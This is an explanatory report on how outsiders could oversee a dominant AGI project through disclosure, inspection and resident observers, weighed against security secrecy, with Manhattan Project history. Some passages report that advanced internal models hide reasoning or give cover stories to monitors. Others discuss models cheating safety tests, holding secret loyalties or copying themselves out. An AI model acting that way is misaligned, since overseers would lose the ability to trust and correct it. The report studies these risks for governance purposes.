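# Transparency, inspection and resident observers inside a dominant AGI project

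## What a dominant AGI project is and what outsiders need to know about it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, but some definitions are more demanding than others. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, sets a high standard. It defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

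A dominant AGI project is a single company, state programme or joint programme well ahead of all others in building AGI. Governments, investors and the public would want to know what the project could do and what its leaders planned to do next. Much of what they now know about AI companies is available to them because several companies are building AI. Proposals for disclosure, inspection and resident observers are meant to replace the information they would lose if one project dominated.

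No dominant project exists as of December 2026. Several companies compete at the frontier, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In late November, *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) gave Anthropic's and OpenAI's models the same score, 174, and the following week *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) still described a contest. No government or international body is publicly known to run a frontier effort, an observation also made in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025). State ownership was still debated in 2026. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) argued against it in June, and *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) called for it in October.

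### Three forms it could take

In a state-run national programme, one government takes over frontier development. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a programme like the Manhattan Project in its 2024 report, and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, worked out what safeguards such a programme would need. The government might not have to nationalise anything. The Defense Production Act lets it compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of materials, so it could stop rival training runs by monopolising the necessary computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse says it is contested whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

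A joint programme would belong to several states. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) offers Intelsat, the organisation that states founded to build and own a global satellite system, as an alternative to the usual comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN. Under its proposal, the nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would hold 52% of the votes. Deploying a model, or releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would require a two-thirds majority and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The US could decide most other questions alone, so the other founders' influence would depend heavily on learning early what the project was doing.

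A company could also pull ahead of its competitors. Bostrom describes a publicly traded "AGI Corp". Private investors, sovereign wealth funds and foreign governments buy its shares, perhaps with a 20% cap for any one country. The host government may help it with subsidies or by holding competitors back.

The project's form determines who its members are, meaning the states, agencies or shareholders that jointly own or fund it and so have a claim to information about it. In AGI Corp, that claim would start from ordinary company law, which gives shareholders accounts and annual meetings, but these reveal little about what a model can do.

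### How outsiders learn about AI companies today

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists what makes a released AI system visible to people outside the company: its entry to the market, user reports, analysis by researchers, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Most of these give outsiders less information when one project leads.

When products compete, customers and academics can give two systems the same task and see which one fails. Rivals are better placed than either group to find a flaw, and they have a commercial reason to publish it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats the loss of scrutiny by rivals as one of the main drawbacks of centralisation, since few others have both the skill and the motive to expose malpractice.

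Outsiders can also judge a developer by comparing it with its competitors. They may not know whether three weeks of safety testing is short, but they can see that another company took three months. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) expect developers to improve their practices when a competitor shows better ones. They also describe how a company can excuse its weak internal governance by pointing to a rival whose governance is weaker. A dominant project would have neither this pressure to improve nor this excuse.

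Engineers who change employers bring a sense of what is normal elsewhere, and some move to universities, evaluators or regulators. When one project is far ahead of the field, its engineers have no comparable project to join. If the project is national, there could also be fewer independent experts, because, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it may have drafted many or even most of the AI companies' staff.

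The press also depends on insiders. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside two competing companies. A reporter covering a single project would have only one set of insiders to approach, and they would risk prosecution for talking if the work were classified.

### Internal deployment

Public release is outsiders' most direct source of information, because anyone can test a model that is on sale. Internal deployment removes that source. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and its Voice Engine, finished in late 2022, reached the public only in early 2024.

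Stix and colleagues give two reasons why companies might hold their best models back for longer, or for good. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more for building the next model than for serving customers, and a company that expects the first AGI to take the whole market would not want competitors to study its progress. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) adds that release is becoming more expensive, since it requires classifiers to catch misuse, user interfaces, legal review, and extra training for tasks such as slide design that are unnecessary for research. Release could also provoke a political backlash over jobs. As progress speeds up, the same delay in months leaves a larger gap in ability between released and internal models. A dominant project would have less reason to hide its progress from competitors, but it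 would also have no competitor forcing it to sell its best models.

According to sources Mills interviewed, Anthropic and OpenAI both already have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and people in both companies are debating whether to reserve future models for internal use. Outsiders saw the power of one such model when an Anthropic mathematician used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. They have seen others through security incidents. Even when companies' released products are equally capable, one company may therefore be ahead, and a project could become dominant before anyone outside noticed.

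Patel would close the gap with a rule that no model may help build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. Patel argues that a developer that does not trust its monitoring enough to let customers use a model should trust the model even less to design the next generation. Under the rule, outsiders would regularly see what the strongest models can do, but they would learn less about what those models do inside the company, because customers cannot test them under the same conditions. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that they can let internal models change the company's code or launch training runs.

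### Five kinds of information

What outsiders may want to know falls into five kinds, each with its own harm if they remain ignorant.

| Kind of information | What an outsider would ask | What ignorance allows |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What can the strongest internal model do that the public one cannot? | Governments and companies fail to prepare defences, for instance against cyberattacks |
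| Plans | What will the project train next, and which powers will it hand to its models? | Members hear of a decision when they can no longer stop it |
| Use of computing power | How much goes to internal models, and for which tasks? | The project accelerates, or runs undeclared work, without anyone noticing |
| Safety evidence | Which tests did the models pass, and could they have cheated? | A model that deceives its developers gains a hold on the systems that build its successors |
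| Whose interests the AI serves | Whom do the developers train it to obey when instructions conflict? | A small group seizes power with AI that is loyal to it alone |

The list by Charnock and colleagues comes closest to this one. They sort what developers should disclose about internal models under capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They ask, for example, whether models usually run for seconds or days without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They cover computing power through the share of internal inference (computation spent running models rather than training them) that goes to internally deployed models. A shift towards internal use can show how fast a developer is automating its own research. Their list has no heading for plans or for whose interests the AI serves, although they do ask roughly how many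 employees can use the internal models and how senior those employees are.

Some of this is easier to learn from outside than the rest. Electricity use roughly indicates how much computing a site does, but not what the computing is for. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that even an inspector standing in the data centre would find no physical trace to separate permitted computation from prohibited. Capabilities are easier to demonstrate, and early notice of them helps defenders prepare. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a 2026 essay, discusses Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. It argues that such a model reduces the number of people a plotter needs to cause targeted disruption. It also finds a useful precedent in Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to strengthen the defences of critical organisations before deploying the model. Such a scheme requires the developer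 to tell those organisations in advance what the model can do.

The project itself may be mistaken about whether its models are safe. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or supply a cover story to satisfy human monitors. An outsider who receives only a list of passed tests will repeat any mistake the developers made, so outsiders also need to know how the developers ran the tests.

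Whom the AI systems serve is probably the hardest thing for outsiders to establish. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* describes how a chief executive could use AI's research and hacking skills to instil "secret loyalties" in AI systems, so that they serve one person without anyone else being able to detect it. The danger is greatest when a single project has substantially more powerful systems than its competitors. One recommended remedy is to include a rule against helping with coups in the model spec, the document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Publishing the spec shows outsiders what the developer says it intends, but they can't tell from the document whether the trained model matches it.

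### Disclosure, inspection and resident observation

Outsiders could get this information through three obligations on the project. Disclosure requires the project to report agreed facts to agreed audiences. On-site inspection gives outsiders agreed rights to come in and check what the project has declared. Resident observation places people from an outside body at the project permanently or for long periods. The independent evaluators who began working inside AI companies in 2026 are an early example.

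Of the three, disclosure is the easiest to set up and the easiest to abuse. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody can check the report, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because regulators can hold a written record against the company later. That argument is weaker for a dominant project, because fewer people would be in a position to have evidence that exposes a false statement. Kwon and Casper find a related circular problem in existing and proposed laws, where regulators need information about internal systems to oversee them but could compel that information only through oversight.

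Inspection solves the problem of trust while inspectors are present, but internal systems change between visits. Products for sale have versions and release dates, whereas Kwon and Casper observe that a company can continuously retrain an internal system and connect it to others, which leaves no natural moment for a check. These continuous changes are the main argument for resident observers, and the argument is stronger for AI than for a factory whose equipment changes little from month to month.

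The project has obligations to both its members and the public. Members need enough detail to vote, withhold money or object in time. The public needs to know whether the project is safe and whom it serves, which often requires less technical detail. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar split for companies, with a high-level public report and fuller private ones for regulators and trusted evaluators. A project has good reason to withhold some details, since knowing how it guards its model weights would help a thief steal them.

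### One Western project or several

The debate over whether the West should have a single AGI project also covers competition with China and the protection of secrets. For oversight, the main question is whether rules can constrain a single project as rival developers now constrain each other.

Forethought's 2024 analysis argues that a single project could adopt checks and balances, including broad transparency about its capabilities and risk analyses, but that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A later leadership could drop them, whereas a company whose customers have alternatives must keep satisfying those customers. A single project would also be closer to the US government, leaving fewer independent centres of power to object. The researchers' best guess is that centralisation is "probably net bad", mainly because it concentrates power, though they call the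 question very unclear and label the piece a rough research note.

The counterargument is that a well-designed project can include its own opposition. Forethought argues in a later note on an international project that founding states would demand checks because each would fear that another might disempower it. Those states would then have a stake in defending the checks, whereas a purely national programme may lack defenders with such a stake. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralise, identifies a different advantage, which is that a government project could set one threshold for pausing development without worrying that a less careful competitor would carry on.

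Nobody has tested any of these claims on an AGI project. Part of the disagreement is political, about how long a powerful organisation will keep rules it is able to ignore. The same doubts apply to a company that becomes dominant on its own. For that case, Forethought suggests, among other measures, requiring the company to sell cheap access to models close to its best. This is meant to stop the company from hoarding capabilities, but it would also let outsiders test them.

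### Oversight inside a US government project

Hastings-Woodhouse gives a detailed design for the national form. It begins with the technical teams, who would see a danger first and would report on a regular schedule, such as quarterly, whenever the project increases its effective computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows one of a list of specified capabilities. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, the US system for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for such messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take the dispute to a panel anonymously, through a surrogate who would speak for them.

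A civilian board of technical experts would oversee the teams, with legal authority from Congress and the same access to data centres, information and personnel as contractors on the site. The board would vote before the project trained a large model, used it internally or gave it new permissions. Each step would need a supermajority and a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the step is safe. The board would therefore know of plans in advance and could refuse them. A special inspector general could audit the safety work, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe but would not be responsible for managing it.

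The design covers capabilities and safety evidence thoroughly, but it covers whose interests the AI serves less fully. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside its scope, apart from listing an internal coup among the crises to plan for, and keeps strategic uses of AI out of the board's remit as far as possible. Nearly all the information also stays within the US government. If the project took the form of a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general would report on it to Congress twice a year, and the public would see those reports within 60 days, except for anything that threatened national security. Allied governments would have no seat and receive no regular reports. The US would inform China only if it paused the project over catastrophic risk, in which case it would disclose the pause and, ideally, share verifiable evidence of the capabilities that had alarmed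 it.

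## What the project has reason to keep secret

Some of what a dominant AGI project knows could do great harm if misused, and every outsider who learns it could pass it on. The project's leaders could make this case for keeping five things secret: the model weights, the ideas behind the training, the security arrangements, the dangerous knowledge that models produce, and the fact that a model can do something new. The case is stronger for some of these than for others, partly because staff can change a leaked password within the hour but can't recall a copied model.

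### Model weights

Whoever copies the weights gets a finished model without paying for the research, data and computing power behind it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 paper from the US research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run a stolen model, a thief also needs enough computing power and the model's architecture, which may be deducible from the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND estimated the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Rival states and companies would gain most, but any criminal group able to rent the chips would also gain.

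The loss of a model's weights is permanent. RAND counts one leading model lost this way, or two on a looser reading. Meta's language model leaked in 2023, and one from the French company Mistral leaked in early 2024. Both cases give a project some reason to be wary of outsiders, since Meta had sent its weights to outside researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers. But those outsiders held the files, and an observer rarely needs to.

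### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades the protection of weights by the strongest attacker that it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
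| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

A system at one of RAND's first four security levels should "likely" stop the attackers it is designed for, whereas for SL5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim it stops most of them. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the experts it consulted thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

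A non-profit task force that includes security staff from the AI companies has drafted a more detailed design for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is meant to enable companies to reach the level by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The draft sorts staff into five grades of sensitivity. Only people in the highest grade may enter the secure area unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Vetting for the upper grades includes interviews with the candidate and referees, and some restrictions continue after a person leaves. Two people must authorise any sensitive operation on the weights.

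The secure area is a sealed, soundproofed enclosure with interlocking doors at each entrance. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and shielding that stops radio emissions from escaping. Its network has no outside connection. The weights are stored on that network in separate "enclaves", each confined to one building, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run.

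These rules would make an observer's work awkward but would not exclude observers. Under the draft, people without the top clearance could enter if a cleared employee escorted them continuously and someone logged everything they did, so an inspector could enter, though without a phone.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether companies could vet staff this thoroughly without government powers. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first. Some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services, which they disclose. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, also want Washington to treat the companies' security as its own responsibility, and Nevo, in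 *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. A government that guarded the project would also have a large say in which outsiders could enter it.

### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, which makes them harder to steal. Thiergart and colleagues propose a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave in a given time. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the limit is one gigabyte a day. Copying the model through that connection would take 2,000 days, about five and a half years, even if nobody noticed the attempt. A page of text describing a new training method takes up only a few kilobytes, so it would pass in under a second, and an engineer could also carry it out from memory.

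The limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that staff legitimately need to send out. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought them ineffective and seriously harmful to legitimate work.

### Algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's levels to the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. A stolen technique can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, although, unlike a stolen model, it can't be used on its own. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on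 people's judgements of its answers. A rival that obtained this technique before publication could have made each of its own models much more usable.

Most thieves could not exploit a major training technique, because they would also need chips, data and skilled engineers. Its theft would mainly benefit other advanced developers and the states behind them, though a poorer thief could sell it to one of these. But small teams could use cheap methods for improving a model after its main training, because they could apply them to models that anyone can download. Nobody can take back a leaked idea, but it loses value as others discover or surpass it. Some insights give an advantage for only weeks, and others may do so for years.

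Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who consistently ranked human intelligence as the top threat. This includes bribery, extortion and planted job candidates, as well as employees who say too much at a conference. Technical controls do little against these threats. The recommended defence is to divide the work into compartments so that few people know everything. At the highest level, this means government-style clearance, a ban on remote work, travel restrictions and even living quarters on site.

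No one at that level may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This makes oversight much harder, because an observer has to see across compartments to judge the whole project, and could end up knowing more than almost any employee. An overseeing body could divide its own staff in the same way, but someone would still have to combine their findings.

### Security arrangements and dangerous knowledge

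Details of how the project protects its weights would help a thief, and might also help a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out, which Thiergart and colleagues count as a kind of insider threat. After a leak, the project can replace keys and passwords quickly, but a flaw in a building or a chip may take years to correct. This argument for secrecy applies to particulars, not general principles. The SL5 draft is public, and the security staff who contributed to it evidently thought the broad design safe to publish.

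A model's output can itself be dangerous, especially when it concerns biological weapons or cyberattacks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) that recent models have crossed developers' own thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Small groups without experts would gain the most from such help, since a large state can employ its own scientists. Once a working recipe for a pathogen spreads, no one can withdraw it, and countermeasures may take a long time to develop.

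Disclosing software flaws is less dangerous because a vendor can issue a fix, but the fix helps only those who install it. RAND cites the SamSam ransomware, which attacked systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws identified between 2010 and 2012. The usual practice is to tell the vendor first and the public later.

With both kinds of knowledge, the evidence of danger can itself be dangerous. An evaluator may have to read a model's answers to confirm that it gives real help with a weapon, but the public needs only the conclusion.

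### The fact of a capability

The news that a model can do something is sometimes sensitive even if the method stays secret, because rivals learn from it that a line of research works and can invest in it with less risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer some advances, such as the idea of a model that reasons before answering. An announcement can't be taken back, although its value to rivals falls once they would have made the discovery anyway.

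If a model could break a widely used cipher, a government might want to keep that secret, because its intelligence service would want to keep using the weakness and disclosure would show attackers where to look. But banks and hospitals would need to know about the weakness to replace the cipher. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on a secret effort by the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, amid alarm over encryption, and likened it to a secret regulatory regime. In a case like that, the oversight of a capability is kept secret along with the capability itself. Of the five items, this is the one where the arguments for secrecy and disclosure are hardest to separate, because the people who most need the warning include those the secret endangers.

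### Classification and "born secret" information

Governments protect such information mainly by classification, which makes disclosure to unauthorised people unlawful. Under the need-to-know rule, a person may read a classified document only if they have a clearance and also need the information for their work.

In the United States, most information is secret only once an official classifies it, but atomic information is the exception. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the US rules, Congress continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and named the protected category "Restricted Data". Under the 1954 Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even in a private laboratory, which lawyers call "born secret". Some outsiders can still get access to Restricted Data through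 a system in federal regulations called *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*.

Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* argues that these rules may well apply to AI already, and may override attempts by US states to regulate nuclear and radiological information risks. If so, a company whose model worked out part of a nuclear weapon design could not lawfully show that work to an uncleared evaluator, even though no official had ever classified it. Extending the doctrine from nuclear content to AI research in general would be a much larger legal step, and it is unclear how far the First Amendment protects AI development.

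The SL5 draft of 2026 would apply similar rules within a private company. It adapts the US specification for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, replacing classified information with "SL5-protected information" and government clearance with the company's own. The company's chief security officer may act as the accrediting authority. In that case, an outside body would depend on an officer of the company it oversees to admit its observers.

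The rules on disclosure can also be secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, wrote in October that the administration had not published its framework for AI models. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Foreign members of a joint project could not plan around a limit they were not allowed to see.

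### How much risk an observer adds

If each observer independently has a probability *p* of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among *n* observers is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an illustrative *p* of 0.5%, that chance is about 3% a year for six observers and about 63% for 200, so a small team is much easier to defend than a large one.

The project's staff could also leak secrets, as the wartime spies inside the Manhattan Project did, so the relevant figure is how much risk observers add. If 100 employees know a secret and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is already 39%. Six observers with the same chance of leaking raise it to 41%. But observers may also catch leaks by others, or weaknesses that make leaks easy. If their presence lowered each employee's chance of leaking from 0.5% to 0.47%, the total risk would be no higher than before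 they came.

This calculation can understate the risk from observers. A foreign government might choose observers for their willingness to report home, in which case their *p* would be far above an employee's and they would not act independently. The calculation also leaves out how much each leak reveals, and an observer who sees several compartments can give away more. Both problems depend on who the observers are and what they see, so the project can reduce them without excluding all observers.

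Companies already risk exposing their secrets when it suits them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential, but point out that companies routinely share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and the testers they hire to break into their systems. Gomez and colleagues find that access to technical information such as code and logs makes an audit more reliable but also increases the security risk. An observer studying who approves a training run may need only documents and interviews. Having technical specialists work in a controlled room can limit what they take away.

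### Evidence of theft and copying

The largest recent accusations concern distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they say the companies broke terms of use and evaded regional restrictions to do it on an industrial scale. China dismissed the accusations, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*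 (2026) reported.

The routes in the advisory's summary are all forms of customer access, which require neither the weights nor an accomplice inside the developer. The companies allegedly sent requests through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers, used proxies known as "transfer stations" to hide their locations, and shared premium subscriptions among teams. If the accusations are right, others can copy some of a model's abilities from its answers even when the developer guards its weights perfectly. A dominant project that kept its best model internal would close these routes, though rivals would then have more reason to recruit its staff or its observers.

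The advisory therefore supports strict control of model outputs, but it doesn't show whether inspectors or evaluators leak. Millions of requests leave records that a company can count, but a conversation over dinner usually leaves none, so the known cases probably understate how much people give away.

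## Who was told about the Manhattan Project, and what secrecy cost

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, is the nearest historical case of a dominant project that tried to keep everything secret. General Leslie Groves of the US Army Corps of Engineers ran it. Its main sites were Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated uranium; Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium; the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago; and Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. When President Roosevelt approved the project in March 1942, he demanded "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to treat this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project.

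### Groves's rule and how he enforced it

The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how Groves compartmentalised almost all of the project's work, giving people only the information they needed for their jobs. No one in the Army, the executive branch or Congress got access by rank alone. Managers put staff in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. They also split up blueprints and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers, so that no one could infer what a plant was for. At Oak Ridge's electromagnetic plant, officials told workers a plausible but false story about what they were making.

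Scientists at different sites needed permission to compare results. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, to agree on what information the two laboratories could exchange. They named the people who could exchange it and excluded information about production reactors, weapons and schedules. Scientists at the two sites could discuss the most sensitive matters only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago.

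Groves's security division had eleven branch offices across the country and undercover agents in the laboratories and plants. Its censors checked some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) cites the project's declassified history, which records more than 1,500 investigations of loose talk and other leaks. In one of them, agents traced sermons about uranium-235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who broke the rules usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. The project's historians thought that patriotism and loyalty to the troops had done more for secrecy than the threat of punishment.

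Scientists complained bitterly that compartmentalization delayed their work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the project could have had uranium bombs eighteen months earlier if the people who held the relevant facts had been free to put them together. That figure is one critic's estimate, and it can't be tested. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month because the policy depressed him. Groves believed that compartments made people work faster by keeping them to their own tasks, but he accepted a looser rule at the laboratory where the hardest scientific problems came together.

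At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer controlled security inside the main technical area. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he gave written material to anyone it would help to work better or keep secrets more easily. He did not regulate conversation, and scientists heard about problems from across the laboratory at a weekly colloquium. Groves objected to the colloquium, and the two men compromised by admitting scientific staff but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at Oak Ridge and Chicago, although Los Alamos needed this information. In return for this internal freedom, residents accepted censored mail, restricted travel and a fence around the whole community.

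### Seven legislators and a hidden budget

Congress paid for the bomb, but at first no one there knew about it, because the War Department used money already granted to the Army. By early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, too much to take from existing Army funds, so Roosevelt told his officials to brief the leaders of both parties. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and the science administrator Vannevar Bush briefed three House leaders. In June, Stimson and Bush gave four senators the same briefing.

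These seven learned a good deal, including the cost, the weapon's likely power and its place in the war plans. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, uses the briefings to rebut the common belief that Congress played no part. The House leaders told a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question certain items, and the War Department concealed its requests under headings such as "Expediting Production". The project did depend on these legislators, as Pry argues, but they had heard about it only from the people running it, and they used their authority to stop colleagues asking questions.

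By February 1945 this arrangement was failing. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Stimson's deputy Patterson (1945) reported "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. He explained that the sites employed 120,000 people, so members were hearing rumours of waste from their constituents. Albert Engel, a congressman from Michigan, had also heard that a barrel of the new substance could keep Berlin burning for a year, and he threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. Either he misled them, or an official who supervised part of the project's funding could not judge what the money was for. Patterson recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being".

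Engel eventually got his visit in May 1945, when he and four other members of the House Appropriations Committee spent two days at Oak Ridge, guided by Groves and the district engineer. They returned convinced that the Army had spent the money well, and ready to support the next budget. The visit dealt with the complaint about waste but gave Congress no say in whether or how to use the bomb, which was first used about three months later.

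Wellerstein points out that project leaders had a particular reason to fear Congress. If Germany had learned of the project, it probably could not have stopped it, but Congress could have cut its funding or forced a public debate. Some of the secrecy therefore protected the project from Congress, which had the constitutional power to end it.

### Truman, turned away and then briefed

Harry Truman came across the project in 1943 as chairman of a Senate committee investigating the defence programme. In a telephone call that June, transcribed in *Truman* (2005), Stimson told him that the plant at Pasco, near Hanford, belonged to a secret development that only two or three men in the world knew about. Far more people knew than that. In the same month, Oppenheimer was writing rules for how the scientists at Los Alamos could share information about it. Truman dropped the matter. When his committee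 later decided to visit Pasco, the War Department refused. According to Pry, Truman still did not know about the project when he was vice-president.

Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Stimson mentioned the project to the new president, Truman, soon afterwards but did not press it because Truman was under so much pressure, as he explained in *Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman* (Stimson, 1945). The first full briefing, on 25 April, lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought a 23-page report. He later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers."

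Truman may have misunderstood what he was approving. In July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one" and that the victims would be soldiers and sailors, not women and children. Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, thinks this mistake was sincere, though he acknowledges that most scholars disagree. He also doubts that Truman realised two bombs would fall in quick succession. On 10 August, the day after the second bomb fell, Marshall wrote that the Army was not to release a third over Japan without the president's express authority. If Wellerstein is right, Stimson and Groves told the president what they were obliged to tell him, and he still did not understand the decision. Such a briefing gives an overseer little protection when the subject is new, the meeting is short and every adviser in the room works for the project.

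### The British as partners and residents

Britain had done important early work on the bomb but could not afford a full programme during the war. When its officials and scientists arrived in late 1942, they found Americans using compartmentalisation as an excuse to withhold information. Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943.

The *Quebec Agreement*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, set up a Combined Policy Committee of American, British and Canadian members to agree the programme of work and keep every part of it under review. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information. American and British scientists working on the same part of the project could exchange research freely. The governments would arrange exchanges about the design and operation of large plants case by case. Neither government could pass information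 to a third party without the other's consent, so Britain had a say in what the Americans published.

Britain sent nineteen people to Los Alamos under the physicist James Chadwick. Like resident observers, they lived on the site and saw the work from day to day, but they had come to help build the bomb, not to inspect it. Their usefulness gave the Americans a reason to let them in, but it also meant that they would take what they learned home with them. Groves worried about this. A post on Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, describes how he personally interviewed Joseph Rotblat, a member of the British mission who had refused to take British or American nationality. Groves also kept a group of French scientists in Canada, away from the main American sites.

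### The spies at Los Alamos

One member of the British mission, the German refugee Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the design of the bomb. So did Theodore Hall, an American who was the youngest scientist at Los Alamos. Neither knew about the other. David Greenglass, a US Army sergeant at the laboratory, also helped Soviet agents. Counterintelligence officers caught suspects at Berkeley and Chicago during the war, but they did not learn of the spying at Los Alamos until after the war, and the British arrested Fuchs only in 1950.

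Excluding the British would have kept out Fuchs, the obvious argument against admitting a partner's staff, but not Hall, an American whose material confirmed and supplemented what Fuchs supplied. The laboratory's loose internal rules probably helped both men. Tighter rules would have limited what they learned and slowed the work somewhat, although a designer like Fuchs needed to know a great deal to do his job.

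Project leaders expected a vigorous German espionage campaign but found no evidence of one. Secrecy seems to have kept the bomb from the wartime enemies, but not from the Soviet Union, an ally with sympathisers inside the project. By mid-1945 Soviet intelligence knew more about the bomb's design than almost any member of Congress did.

### Dissent that did not reach the president

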